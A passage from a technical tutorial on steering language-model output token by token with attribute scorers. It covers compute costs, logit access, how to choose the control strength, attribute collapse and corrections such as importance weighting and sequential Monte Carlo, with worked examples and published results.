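With a graded scorer, the failure is harder to notice. If three candidates have control likelihoods of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, rescaling gives exactly the same distribution as likelihoods of 1, 1 and 0.5, so decoding continues with no sign of a problem. GeDi's filter does not help, because it always keeps some tokens, even when all the candidates are bad.

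The sum of the products before rescaling, 0.365 in the worked example, can help detect problems. Lipkin and colleagues use the corresponding sum for yes-or-no constraints and treat a low value as a sign that only a few improbable tokens can continue the text. If only k candidates were kept, a low sum could also mean that k was too small. Scoring more candidates would show which is the case.

### Adding several attributes

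With two attributes c₁ and c₂, each logit becomes

z[v] + λ₁ · ln P(c₁ | prefix + v) + λ₂ · ln P(c₂ | prefix + v)

At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, this is Bayes' rule for texts with both attributes if the two are conditionally independent, meaning that once the prefix and candidate are known, learning that the finished text has c₁ does not change the probability that it has c₂. Yang and Klein thought this was roughly true of metre, rhyme and sentence endings. Many attributes that people want together, such as politeness and friendliness, are clearly not independent.

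Suppose a reply can continue with "glad" or "fine", and the base model gives these words probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The reply has a 0.8 chance of being polite after "glad" and a 0.4 chance after "fine", and its chances of being friendly are the same. Most polite replies are also friendly, so the chance of being both is 0.75 after "glad" and 0.35 after "fine".

| Next token | Base probability | Product of the two scores | True chance of both | Result with the product | Correct result |
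|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glad | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| fine | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The product favours "glad" by a factor of 4, when the correct factor is about 2.1, because it counts much the same evidence twice. If the two attributes always occurred together, adding both scores would be the same as steering for one of them at λ = 2.

For attributes that rarely occur together, multiplying the scores instead overestimates the joint probability. If a text can be brief or exhaustive but not both, two scores of 0.5 multiply to 0.25 even though the true probability is zero. A single scorer trained on texts labelled for both attributes avoids these errors, but the user can then no longer combine ready-made scorers. Training the second scorer only on texts that have the first attribute is also exact, because P(c₁, c₂ | x) = P(c₁ | x) · P(c₂ | x, c₁).

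Yang and Klein faced this problem in their topic experiments, where words such as "orbit" and "planet" often appear together. They acknowledge that treating listed words as independent may be imperfect. Weighting each of the N words by 4/N limits the problem, because doubling a list with near-synonyms does not double the total weight. DExperts extends in the same way, by adding the logits of further experts and subtracting those of further anti-experts, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

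### What scoring costs

Scoring takes less compute when the scorer can reuse its work on earlier tokens. A classifier such as BERT reads in both directions, so adding a token changes its internal values for every earlier token, and it must process the whole text again for each candidate. A one-directional transformer computes a token's values only from that token and the ones before it, so the software can store these values and process just the new token. With 20 candidates per step and a text of 100 tokens, the two-directional classifier processes 101,000 tokens in total and the one-directional model processes 2,000. Deng and Raffel chose a one-directional reward model for this reason. However, tracking and copying stored values for all k candidates takes memory, which reduces the number of texts the software can generate at once.

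Even with stored values, scoring every token in the vocabulary separately would be impractical. By Deng and Raffel's estimates, running GPT-2 Small on each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would take about 6,000 times as much computation as running GPT-2 Large. GeDi and DExperts avoid this by using two passes per step.

The table compares the total computation or time needed to generate a token with that needed by the base model alone. Deng and Raffel made the estimates by counting arithmetic operations. The measured ratios come from the times Liu and colleagues recorded for continuations of up to 20 tokens on one graphics card.

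| Method | Extra work per token | Estimate, GPT-2 Large | Estimate, LLaMA 65B | Measured, GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | two passes of GPT-2 Medium | 1.9× | 1.01× | 2.9× |
| DExperts | two passes of GPT-2 Large | 3.0× | 1.02× | 3.6× |
| RAD, k = 20 | 20 passes of GPT-2 Small | 3.4× | 1.03× | not tested |
| PPLM | gradient steps through the base model | 4.0× | 4.0× | 270× |

The measured times for GeDi and DExperts are somewhat above the estimates, as expected, since the estimates leave out moving data and combining the results. With small experts, DExperts took only twice as long as the base model.

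The estimate for PPLM is misleading because it assumes one gradient step per token, while Liu and colleagues used ten. Ten steps would raise the estimate to about 31 times the baseline. The rest of the gap may come from running many texts in parallel, since the base model took less than 5 milliseconds per token in this test.

Krause and colleagues timed the generation of 256-token texts with GPT-2 XL. The base model took 0.060 seconds per token, GeDi 0.095 and PPLM with ten steps 3.116. GeDi took 58% longer than the base model, and PPLM took 52 times as long. FUDGE is also fast, despite its 200 candidates. Yang and Klein used it to generate all 420 topic passages in no more than 15 minutes, compared with a few hours for PPLM. Their topic classifier reads in both directions, so it cannot reuse earlier computation, but it is small enough that this adds little time.

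The low figures for LLaMA 65B assume a GPT-2 scorer, which GeDi and DExperts could not use with LLaMA because the two vocabularies differ. RAD can use one because its reward model needs only the candidate text, which RAD can re-encode in GPT-2's tokens. But its control was weaker on LLaMA 65B. At λ = 100, RAD cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 21.5% to 8.1%, compared with 25.7% to 0.5% on GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suspect that the different tokenizers distort the scores, and recommend a small scorer from the base model's own family.

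In 2023, the smallest LLaMA had seven billion parameters, and running it on 20 candidates would have roughly tripled the compute of the base model alone. Newer families include much smaller models. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 shares a vocabulary with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Going by parameter counts, scoring 20 candidates with the smaller model would add about 30% to the compute, and running it for two passes, as in GeDi, would add about 3%.

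### Checking tokens only when they come up

For yes-or-no constraints, the program can avoid scoring most tokens. Lipkin and colleagues draw a token from the base model and check only that one. If it fails, they remove it, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw again. The accepted token has the same distribution as if they had checked the entire vocabulary, because removing forbidden tokens does not change the relative probabilities of the allowed ones.

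The method typically checks two or three tokens per step. In a test where Llama 3.1 8B had to write strings that matched a pattern, the method took 0.13 seconds per string, compared with 0.10 for the unconstrained model and 6.91 when the program checked every token. The two constrained versions had similar success rates, 99% and 98%.

In principle, a similar method works for graded scores. The program draws a token and accepts it with a probability equal to its control likelihood raised to the power λ. In the worked example at λ = 1, this takes 1/0.365, or 2.7, draws on average. Here, a rejected token must stay in the pool because it may be accepted on the next draw. At high control strengths most draws fail, so scoring a fixed set of candidates is usually better.

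### Access to the logits

To reweight tokens, a program must read the next-token probabilities and choose the token itself. Liu and colleagues showed in 2021 that part of the distribution can be enough. They used their method, DExperts, to steer Ada, a version of GPT-3, through OpenAI's public interface, which returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. DExperts reweighted those 100 and sampled from them. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 51.5% to 11.1%, close to the 12.8% that the same experts achieved on GPT-2 Large with its full nucleus. The experts were fine-tuned GPT-2 models, which could steer GPT-3 because it uses the same vocabulary.

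Commercial interfaces have since become more restrictive. OpenAI's returns probabilities for at most 20 tokens per step, and generally none for reasoning models, which generate hidden intermediate text before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes the error message that such a request produces. Another forum discussion, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. However, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, from January 2026, a developer reports receiving probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, though not when the output had to follow a fixed data format. These are users' reports about the GPT-5 series, and the rules may differ for other models and companies. When an interface does return 20 tokens, the candidate set is as large as RAD's smaller one, but the user's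 program has to send a new request for every token it chooses.

People who run an open-weight model on their own servers have full access to its logits. In vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, users can supply code that changes the logits for the entire vocabulary before sampling, according to its documentation, *Custom Logits Processors*. The server loads this code when it starts and cannot add more later, but each request can carry its own settings, so different users could choose different values of λ. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* contrasts this with TensorRT-LLM, another serving program, which accepts a new function with each request. It also notes that a third program, SGLang, allows custom code if the operator turns the feature on.

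Running a scorer inside such a server is harder than in a research experiment because the server processes many requests together. With 64 requests and 20 candidates each, a classifier like RAD's must score 1,280 texts at every step. A language-model scorer fits more easily because its output has the same shape as the logits, with one row per request and one column per token. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, adds more work. A fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once, so vLLM passes the custom code one row of logits for each drafted token, and the scorer has to evaluate each position.

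## Setting the control strength without losing fluency

In the running example, "The film was", raising the control strength λ from 1 to 3 almost eliminates "boring" and puts "funny" ahead of "long". The table shows how the probabilities of the four words change as λ grows. Its last column gives the chance of a positive review if the base model writes everything after this word.

| λ | boring | long | funny | superb | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of a positive review |
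|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.411 | 0.329 | 0.123 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.248 | 0.508 | 0.241 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.476 | 0.515 | 1.72 | 0.85 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.90 |

Each additional nat adds less control as λ rises. The first 0.32 nats raise the chance of a positive review by 23 percentage points, while the last 1.28 nats add only 5. With no limit on λ, the decoder always writes "superb", however low its probability under the base model. That does no harm here because all four words fit the sentence, but a real vocabulary also contains many words that score highly and make no sense after "The film was".

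### Why users go above 1

Bayes' rule sets λ to 1, but a badly calibrated scorer can then steer too weakly. If a scorer outputs the cube root of each true control likelihood, the four words get 0.46, 0.79, 0.93 and 0.97. Setting λ to 3 cubes these scores and restores the Bayesian result exactly. Real errors are rarely this regular, so a high λ also magnifies the scorer's mistakes.

Users may also want more certainty than Bayes' rule provides. Suppose half of the base model's reviews have a 0.6 chance of counting as positive and the other half have a 0.95 chance. Conditioning at λ = 1 still leaves 39% of the output in the first group. Weighting whole reviews with λ = 10 reduces that to 1%. A company that wants every reply to sound friendly may prefer the stronger setting, although the output no longer represents the friendly replies the base model would write.

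A value of the control strength λ means little outside the system it was set for. When Gu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Medium towards positive sentiment, they varied λ up to 1.6 for DExperts, 6 for FUDGE and 120 for GeDi, stopping in each case before the text degenerated. GeDi needs such high values partly because its length normalisation pushes the class probabilities towards 0.5.

### What too much control looks like

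Gu and colleagues used PPLM to continue the opening "The potato" on a military topic at three control strengths. At the lowest strength, the text described a popular European vegetable and did not mention the military. At the middle strength, the Chinese government launched an "anti-pest attack" on the potato plant, and then the army attacked it. At the highest strength, the text called the potato "one of the world's first war weapons" and a few words later broke down into "it was war war for war".

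The breakdown began just after "one of the world's first". The unsteered model's most likely next tokens there were all about food and farming, such as "vegetables", "crops" and the beginning of "domesticated". PPLM ranked "war" first. Once "war weapons" was part of the prefix, the base model was continuing a sentence that was already false, and the scorer kept steering it toward more military words.

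*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) reports a similar build-up outside attribute control. Its method improves accuracy by steering a model away from a weaker version of its own predictions. The best strength is about 0.5 when the model only scores multiple-choice options, but the usable range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.3 when it writes its own answer, because early changes alter everything that follows.

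Past some point, more strength can even reduce control. *LLMdoctor* (2026), which steers towards human preferences, varied the control strength from 0.2 to 1.4. Agreement with those preferences peaked at 0.8 and then fell, while the variety of the text declined throughout.

### Controlling only where the attribute fits

Gu and colleagues concluded from such cases that the main fault is applying control at every position, including those where the attribute does not belong. Their remedy, CAT-PAW, adds a regulator that multiplies λ by a factor f at each step:

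P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · P(c | x₁…xᵢ)^(λf), rescaled to sum to one

The factor f is the same for all candidates, but it doesn't cancel in the rescaling because it is an exponent on scores that differ between candidates.

The heuristic regulator adds up the probabilities that the base model gives to a list of attribute-related words at the next position, divides the total by a threshold, and multiplies λ by the result. For FUDGE on military topics, the threshold was 0.02, so the control strength is a tenth of λ when the listed words hold 0.2% of the probability and twice λ when they hold 4%. In the potato text, the regulator let the base model continue with "one of the world's first major crops". The text mentioned the British navy later, when "army" and "navy" were among GPT-2's top candidates after "British".

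For sentiment, the list contains both positive and negative words. The regulator therefore strengthens control when the base model is about to write "awful" after "The fruit tastes", since the sentence can turn positive there. It weakens control after "The fruit", when the likely next word is "tastes".

The trainable regulator replaces the list with a small attention layer on top of the frozen base model. Gu and colleagues gave every token in a set of Yelp and Amazon reviews a score from 0 to 1 for its relevance to sentiment, based on word frequencies and another model's attention weights. The layer learns to predict the next token's relevance from the text so far, and f is that prediction divided by a threshold.

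They tested both versions with GPT-2 Medium on two openings that rarely lead to cheerful text, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", and generated 50 continuations of each at every control strength. To summarise the trade-off, they plotted perplexity against the probability of positive sentiment and fitted a straight line through the smooth part of the curve. A slope of 72.47 means that perplexity rises by about 7.2 points when the probability of positive sentiment rises by ten percentage points.

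| Method | Slope with fixed λ | Slope with the trainable regulator | Slope with the heuristic regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 136.68 | 67.06 | 56.84 |
| GeDi | 82.23 | 60.54 | 36.48 |
| FUDGE | 72.47 | 35.68 | 17.68 |
| DExperts | 64.50 | 38.31 | 29.75 |

The word list beat the trained layer on every method. Gu and colleagues blame noise in the automatic relevance labels.

The slopes make the improvement in the text look larger than it is. Averaged over all strengths, the heuristic regulator raised FUDGE's positivity from 43.6% to 46.6% and lowered its perplexity from 64.3 to 62.9. When people rated each version at its best setting, they noticed a bigger difference in sentiment, from an average of 0.09 to 0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, but fluency barely changed. With 15 easier openings, such as "The book", FUDGE's slope fell only from 53.61 to 36.67. That test also used a smaller set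 of candidate tokens, so the openings may not explain the whole difference.

This approach suits detoxification especially well because most positions in a text carry no risk of a toxic word. On two prompts known to provoke abuse, DExperts at its best fixed strength had an average toxicity of 29% and a perplexity of 33.8. With the regulator, toxicity was about the same at 31%, but perplexity fell to 20.8, close to the base model's 19.6.

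The military word list includes "tank", "company" and "win", which are also common in texts that have nothing to do with war. Gu and colleagues also admit that no list captures an attribute such as a clickbait style. The heuristic regulator may also make control less forward-looking. FUDGE can promote "ship" because "ship" makes "Earth" more likely later, but the regulator weakens control wherever listed words are improbable at the next position. This problem did not appear in the topic tests, where the regulator lowered FUDGE's slope and raised its average keyword count on all six topics, but counting keywords would not reveal a loss of unlisted words.

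### Attribute collapse

*Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the scores themselves. It calls the point at which fluency suddenly deteriorates as λ increases "attribute collapse". One collapsed sample from DExperts, steered to be negative about a book, consists mostly of variations on "waste of time" and "stupid".

A high control strength λ can make the text ungrammatical. Suppose the text so far is "The painting" and the scorer, like GeDi's, compares a positive and a negative language model. The positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and the negative one 0.01, so its class probability is 0.909. For "of", the two models give 0.03 and 0.05, so its class probability is 0.375. A word like "of" would be grammatical here, but the class probability of "good" is 2.4 times higher. At λ = 10, this ratio is raised to the tenth power and becomes about 7,000,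 which is enough to outweigh the higher probability that most base models give to the grammatical word.

Air-Decoding replaces each probability p from the two models with −1/ln p before comparing them. This keeps each model's ranking of words but shrinks the gaps between them. "Good" now has values of 0.434 and 0.217, which give a class probability of 0.667, while "of" has a class probability of 0.46. The ratio between the two class probabilities falls to 1.45, or about 40 at λ = 10.

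Part of this is weaker steering, which a lower λ would also provide. Here, a λ of 24 would bring the factor down to 7,000. But the transformation also treats rare words differently. Suppose another word, like "good", is ten times as likely in the positive model as in the negative one, but its probabilities are only 0.00001 and 0.000001. The original formula gives both words a class probability of 0.909, but the transformation lowers the rare word's to 0.545. The decoder therefore favors positive words less when both models give them a low probability at this position, and these are probably the words that don't fit. Zhong and colleagues say they have not investigated the fundamental reason the method works.

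The scorer was trained on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative film reviews, then used to steer GPT-2 Medium on 15 openings. An automatic classifier measured accuracy, and people rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Accuracy | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 26.7 | 3.96 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.9 | 2.60 |
| PPLM | 69.1% | 34.9 | 3.56 |

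The table compares each method at a single strength, which may be unfair to GeDi. Zhong and colleagues ran it at λ = 160, while GeDi's developers used 30 for sentiment, so its fluency may already have collapsed at the higher setting.

A better test is to remove only the transformation. Both versions reached high accuracy, but without the transformation fluency fell steadily as λ rose. Zhong and colleagues also counted how many of the 200 most probable tokens after steering were in the top 200 of both the base model and the scorer. Under strong control, this share settled at about 10% with the transformation and about 1% without it. Without this overlap, the decoder can get a high score from the scorer only by choosing words that the base model rates as very unlikely.

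Perplexity stayed stable as λ rose when the scorer was trained on more than 1,000 examples per class, but with fewer than 500 it kept climbing, even with the transformation. A poor scorer can therefore still make the text less fluent as λ rises.

Higher control strength can make text less varied even when perplexity stays stable. As λ rose from 10 to 140, the share of distinct word pairs in Air-Decoding's text fell from 0.608 to 0.551. The decoder was using a narrower set of safe phrases, which does not raise perplexity and may even lower it.

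### Using uncertainty to set the strength

*ECO Decoding* adjusts the control strength without a word list or extra training. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and ln k if k tokens share it equally. The method aims to preserve the base model's choice when one next word is much more likely than the rest, and to give the scorer more influence when many words would fit. Measurements on a small chatbot support this approach, with an average entropy of 3.0 for prepositions, where grammar leaves little choice, and 5.0 for adjectives.

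At each step, the method computes one entropy for the base model's top candidates, H₁, and another for the classifier's scores on the same candidates, H₂. Each gives a weight:

w₁ = 1 + 1/(1 + H₁) and w₂ = 1 + 1/(1 + H₂)

The decoder then ranks the candidates by

P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)^w₁ · P(c | x₁…xᵢ)^(λw₂)

The weight w₁ is 2 when the base model is certain and 1.25 when 20 candidates are equally likely. The experiments always chose the top-scoring token, so only the ratio of the two exponents matters, and the effective control strength is λw₂/w₁. Both weights lie between 1 and 2, so the effective strength stays between half of λ and twice λ, whereas Gu's regulator can switch control off almost entirely.

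Oddly, the published formula passes the probabilities through a second softmax before computing the entropy, and a softmax over numbers between 0 and 1 is nearly flat. With 20 candidates and a temperature of 1, the weight would be 1.253 instead of 2 for a completely certain model, and 1.250 for a completely uncertain one. If the software follows the formula literally, λ barely changes from step to step, which would make the reported gains hard to explain.

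To compare methods fairly, the researchers tuned λ for each one, with and without entropy weights, until its grammar score matched that of the uncontrolled chatbot. On everyday conversations with the 176-million-parameter chatbot, the entropy weights raised the share of FUDGE's replies with the requested emotion from 76.98% to 81.03%. Three people also rated a small sample of Director's replies and found those with entropy weights more sensible, at 3.15 against 2.75 out of 5.

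The gain on the same conversations almost disappeared with larger models. The table shows the share of replies that had the requested emotion when using Director, the only method tested at every size.

| Base model | Dataset | Fixed strength | Entropy weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, 176M | everyday conversations | 79.94 | 82.82 | 2.88 |
| DialoGPT, 1.1B | everyday conversations | 75.66 | 76.05 | 0.39 |
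| Llama 2, 7B | everyday conversations | 75.43 | 75.66 | 0.23 |
| DialoGPT, 176M | bookings and travel | 73.99 | 75.31 | 1.32 |
| Llama 2, 7B | bookings and travel | 65.73 | 68.45 | 2.72 |

On everyday conversations, Llama 2's gain of 0.23 points amounts to three of the 1,286 test replies, which is too small to suggest that the weights helped. But the larger model gained more than the smaller one on the second dataset, and also when the decoder controlled two attributes at once. The results therefore show no consistent effect of model size, and they don't support the idea that larger models recover better from clumsy control and need less help. Llama 2, from 2023, is also small by current standards.

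Entropy also doesn't measure whether the attribute fits. After "one of the world's first", GPT-2 may assign similar probabilities to "vegetables", "crops" and "foods". The high entropy would then increase the scorer's influence, although none of the plausible words is military. Gu's regulator would limit control in this case because it depends on which words are likely, not only how many.

### Learned strengths and fixed budgets

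Most work from 2026 continues either to adjust the strength at each token or to limit how far steering can go. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* sets the strength by the gap between the two most probable tokens and applies full strength only where they are close. This kept accuracy above the unsteered level at maximum strengths where a fixed setting overshot. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* intervenes only where the base model's entropy exceeds a threshold, but it inserts a token chosen with the reward model's gradients instead of reweighting the candidates.

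*TARo* (Rai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose the strength. It builds on GenARM, which multiplies in a reward model that is itself a language model. At every step, the network takes both models' logits as input and outputs a weight m for the reward model, and the base model gets weight 1 − m. Apart from an overall change in temperature, this is the usual formula with λ = m/(1 − m). The network is trained to make the combined model assign a high probability to good answers, so nobody has to label the right strength for each token.

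The table compares this method against no steering and against a fixed λ of 1. MATH500 tests mathematics, MedXpertQA tests medical reasoning, and the AlpacaEval figure is a win rate for following instructions.

| Base model | Test | No steering | Fixed λ = 1 | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 32.0 | 49.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedXpertQA | 13.0 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
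| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval | 17.3 | 10.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | MATH500 | 60.8 | 56.4 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | MedXpertQA | 11.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | AlpacaEval | 33.6 | 18.9 | 21.6 |

The same fixed control strength raised the score by 17 points on one test and lowered it by 15 on another. The reward models were trained on mathematical reasoning, so they gave little useful guidance on general instructions. The learned strength was never worse than the fixed one, but on Qwen it still fell well short of the unsteered model in following instructions. The controller did not learn to ignore the reward model there, as an ideal one would have.

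*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) takes the second direction and lets the user set a KL divergence instead of a strength. The method aims to stop a capable model from reproducing copyrighted books. At each step, it mixes that model's predictions with those of a "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text, using a numerical search to find the mixing weight that keeps the result within a set KL divergence of the safe model. Any unused allowance carries over to later steps. Because KL divergences add up over the steps, these limits also guarantee a bound for the whole text.

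The same search would work for attribute control, with the distance measured from the base model. In "The film was", a limit of 0.5 nats allows a λ of about 1.4. With a limit of 0.05 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens can move at most 5 nats from the base model. This limit reduces the scorer's influence wherever its scores become extreme. However, the distance does not measure quality, since replacing "boring" with "superb" increases it just as replacing "boring" with nonsense does.

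### A procedure for choosing λ

No published value of λ is safe to copy, because the right one depends on the scorer, the base model, the prompts and the sampling settings. The experiments above suggest the following procedure:

1. Collect prompts like those the system will receive, including some where the base model rarely produces the attribute. Set a portion aside for a final check.
2. Decide how much quality loss is acceptable before looking at any results. *ECO Decoding* allowed no loss in the grammar score. A KL limit per token is an alternative that needs no quality classifier.
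3. Generate several texts per prompt at λ = 0 and then at increasing values, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Continue until the text visibly breaks down, which for a scorer like GeDi's may be above 100.
4. Measure the attribute with a classifier other than the scorer. Measure perplexity and the variety of word pairs as well, since repetitive text can have a low perplexity.
5. Plot control against each measure of quality and look for the bend where quality starts to fall faster than control improves. If the bend lies between two of the tested values, test more values there.
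6. Read samples from both sides of the bend. "One of the world's first war weapons" is grammatical and on topic, and only a reader will notice that it is absurd.
7. Choose the smallest λ that gives enough control within the quality limit, and confirm it on the prompts set aside.

If no value of λ meets both the control and fluency requirements, raising it further is unlikely to help. Better calibration, more training data for the scorer or a regulator that reduces control at unsuitable positions can improve the trade-off. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) replaces the manual search in the common case where the decoder balances a reward against a safety cost. In other cases, changing the base model, the scorer or the number of candidates means repeating the sweep.

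## Correcting errors that arise from choosing one token at a time

Steering token by token samples exactly from P(x|c) only if the control strength λ is 1 and the scorer gives the exact control likelihood of every prefix, as the derivation from Bayes' rule showed. If either condition fails, the decoder samples from a different distribution, even if every text it writes has the attribute. Raising λ until the text is positive enough may therefore not produce samples from P(x|c).

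### A two-step example

Suppose a text consists of an opening, A or B, and an ending, good or bad. The base model opens with A 90% of the time and with B 10%. A good ending follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. The base model therefore writes "A, good" in 9% of texts and "B, good" in another 9%. Among texts with good endings, the two openings are equally common, so a decoder that samples from P(x|c) should open with A half the time.

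| Scorer | Weight on A | Weight on B | Texts opening with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only present violations | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Exact control likelihood, λ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Exact control likelihood, λ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 10% |

The first scorer checks whether the text has already broken the rule. Neither opening has, so A keeps its 90%. At the second step the scorer blocks bad endings, so every text follows the rule. Someone who measured only the success rate would see 100% and miss that the openings are badly out of proportion.

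The third row is wrong for a different reason. The decoder squares 0.1 and 0.9, which are already averages over possible endings, but it should square P(c|x) for each finished text and then average. With a yes-or-no attribute, P(c|x) is 0 or 1 for every finished text, so squaring changes nothing. The correct scores therefore stay at 0.1 and 0.9, and the whole-text target at λ = 2 still opens with A half the time.

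Temperature has the same problem. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between sharpening each token's distribution and sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely endings, while another has a probability of 0.4 and only one ending. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and renormalizes, which raises the first opening's probability to 0.69. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole texts lowers it to 0.18, because each of the first opening's ten texts has a probability of 0.06, compared with 0.4 for the second opening's one text.

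A decoder that checks only the current token can satisfy a constraint at every step and still reach a point where it has almost no sensible way to continue. In an example from Lipkin and colleagues, no word may exceed five characters, and such a decoder can produce "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule.

### The factor that token-by-token decoding leaves out

Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, write down what is missing. Their reward for a token is the logarithm of its probability under a prompt that announces excellent reasoning, minus the logarithm under a prompt that announces wrong reasoning. This is the DExperts ratio with two prompts instead of two fine-tuned models. If rᵢ is the reward for token i, the exact rule for steering by a reward, given earlier, becomes

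P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · exp(λ · rᵢ) · ζ(x₁…xᵢ), rescaled to sum to one

The last factor, ζ, which they call the future correction, is the average of exp(λ · total later reward) over the ways the base model might continue. Ordinary token-by-token decoding sets ζ to 1, which is correct only at the last token. In the example above, the first scorer omits this factor, which is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

Tan and colleagues also bound the error. If every token's reward is between −r_max and r_max, the probabilities at one step are off by at most tanh(λ · r_max · m), where m is the number of later tokens that the decoder ignores. The bound shrinks to zero towards the end of the text but is weak elsewhere. With λ = 0.25 and r_max = 1, it is 0.24 when one token remains, 0.85 with five and 0.99 with ten.

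Their decoder reduces the problem by working in blocks. It extends a pool of partial answers by several tokens each, scores the blocks, keeps the best answers and copies them to refill the pool. On MATH500, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 64.0% with this method and 57.0% with ordinary beam search. Across four models and three tests, the better of two control strengths beat every baseline in 10 of 12 cases, but choosing the strength after seeing the results overstates the method's advantage. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-Math 7B scored 36.9% at λ = 0.25 and 25.8% at λ = 0.7, compared with 29.3% for ordinary beam search. The method also searches for one high-scoring answer, which suits mathematics but does not give a representative sample of texts with a given attribute.

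### Importance weighting

Importance weighting lets the decoder sample from the wrong distribution and repairs the result afterwards. The program generates several complete texts, gives each one a weight, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. If D(x) is the probability that the steered decoder writes x, the weight is

w(x) = P(x) · P(c | x) / D(x)

Statisticians call D the proposal distribution. With the first scorer in the example, the decoder writes "A, good" with probability 0.9, while P(x)P(c|x) is 0.09, so the weight is 0.09/0.9, or 0.1. The weight of "B, good" is 0.09/0.1, or 0.9. If nine of ten texts open with A and one opens with B, each opening has a total weight of 0.9, so the final pick is equally likely to open with either.

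Computing these weights takes almost no extra computation. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a decoder of this kind, the weight is the product of the sums it computes at each step before rescaling, such as the 0.365 in "The film was". In the A and B example, the sum is 1 at the first step and either 0.1 or 0.9 at the second. With an exact scorer and λ = 1, all texts get the same weight, so no correction is needed.

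Weighting can only choose among the openings that were sampled, and a sample of ten texts contains no B 35% of the time. Over many runs, the procedure picks B 10% of the time with one text, 38% with ten and 49% with a hundred.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance weighting also finishes every text before using any weights, although a bad start often shows early. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies the weights while the texts are still growing. Its partial texts are known as particles, and the procedure is as follows:

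1. Start N copies of the prompt, each with a weight of 1.
2. Extend each one by a token drawn from the steered decoder.
3. Multiply each weight by that step's sum before rescaling.
4. If the weights have become too unequal, draw N partial texts at random from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to weight. Strong ones get copied and weak ones disappear. Then make the weights equal again.
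5. Repeat from step 2 until all the texts are complete, and pick one in proportion to its weight.

A common test for step 4 is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For nine weights of 0.1 and one of 0.9, it is 3.6, so the ten texts are equivalent to about 3.6 equally weighted ones. If the program resampled now, the single B text would become five copies on average, and each would then continue separately. Because the copies share a beginning, frequent resampling makes the final texts more alike.

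SMC can also use checks that are too slow for weighted decoding. A decoder that reweights tokens must score many candidates at each step, whereas SMC can multiply the weight by a slow score once per partial text, or only at the end of a line of code. Loula and colleagues used this to run unfinished programs and check them for errors. They tested SMC with ten particles on four tasks: stating the goal of a planning problem, generating drug-like molecules, writing data-science code and writing database queries. The base model was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters for data science and Llama 3.1 with eight billion for the other tasks. Results are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored from 0 to 1 on a standard estimate of drug-likeness.

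| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar enforced at each token | 0.086 | 0.189 | none used | 0.559 |
| The same, with importance weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | none used | 0.597 |
| Grammar, slow check and importance weights | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Grammar, slow check and SMC | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

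The second and third rows differ only in the correction for local choices, which adds about 0.04 on two tasks and nothing on planning goals. Loula and colleagues suggest that the distortion may be milder in code-like tasks than in ordinary prose. The slow checks and the resampling add much more. Some of these checks use information a user may not have, such as a correct plan or a test case, so the gain from the base model to the last row overstates what SMC alone achieves. But the last two rows use the same checks, and resampling still raises the score on planning goals from 0.257 to 0.419. On three of the four tasks, SMC did at least as well as importance weighting did with ten times as many texts.

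### Weights without checking every token

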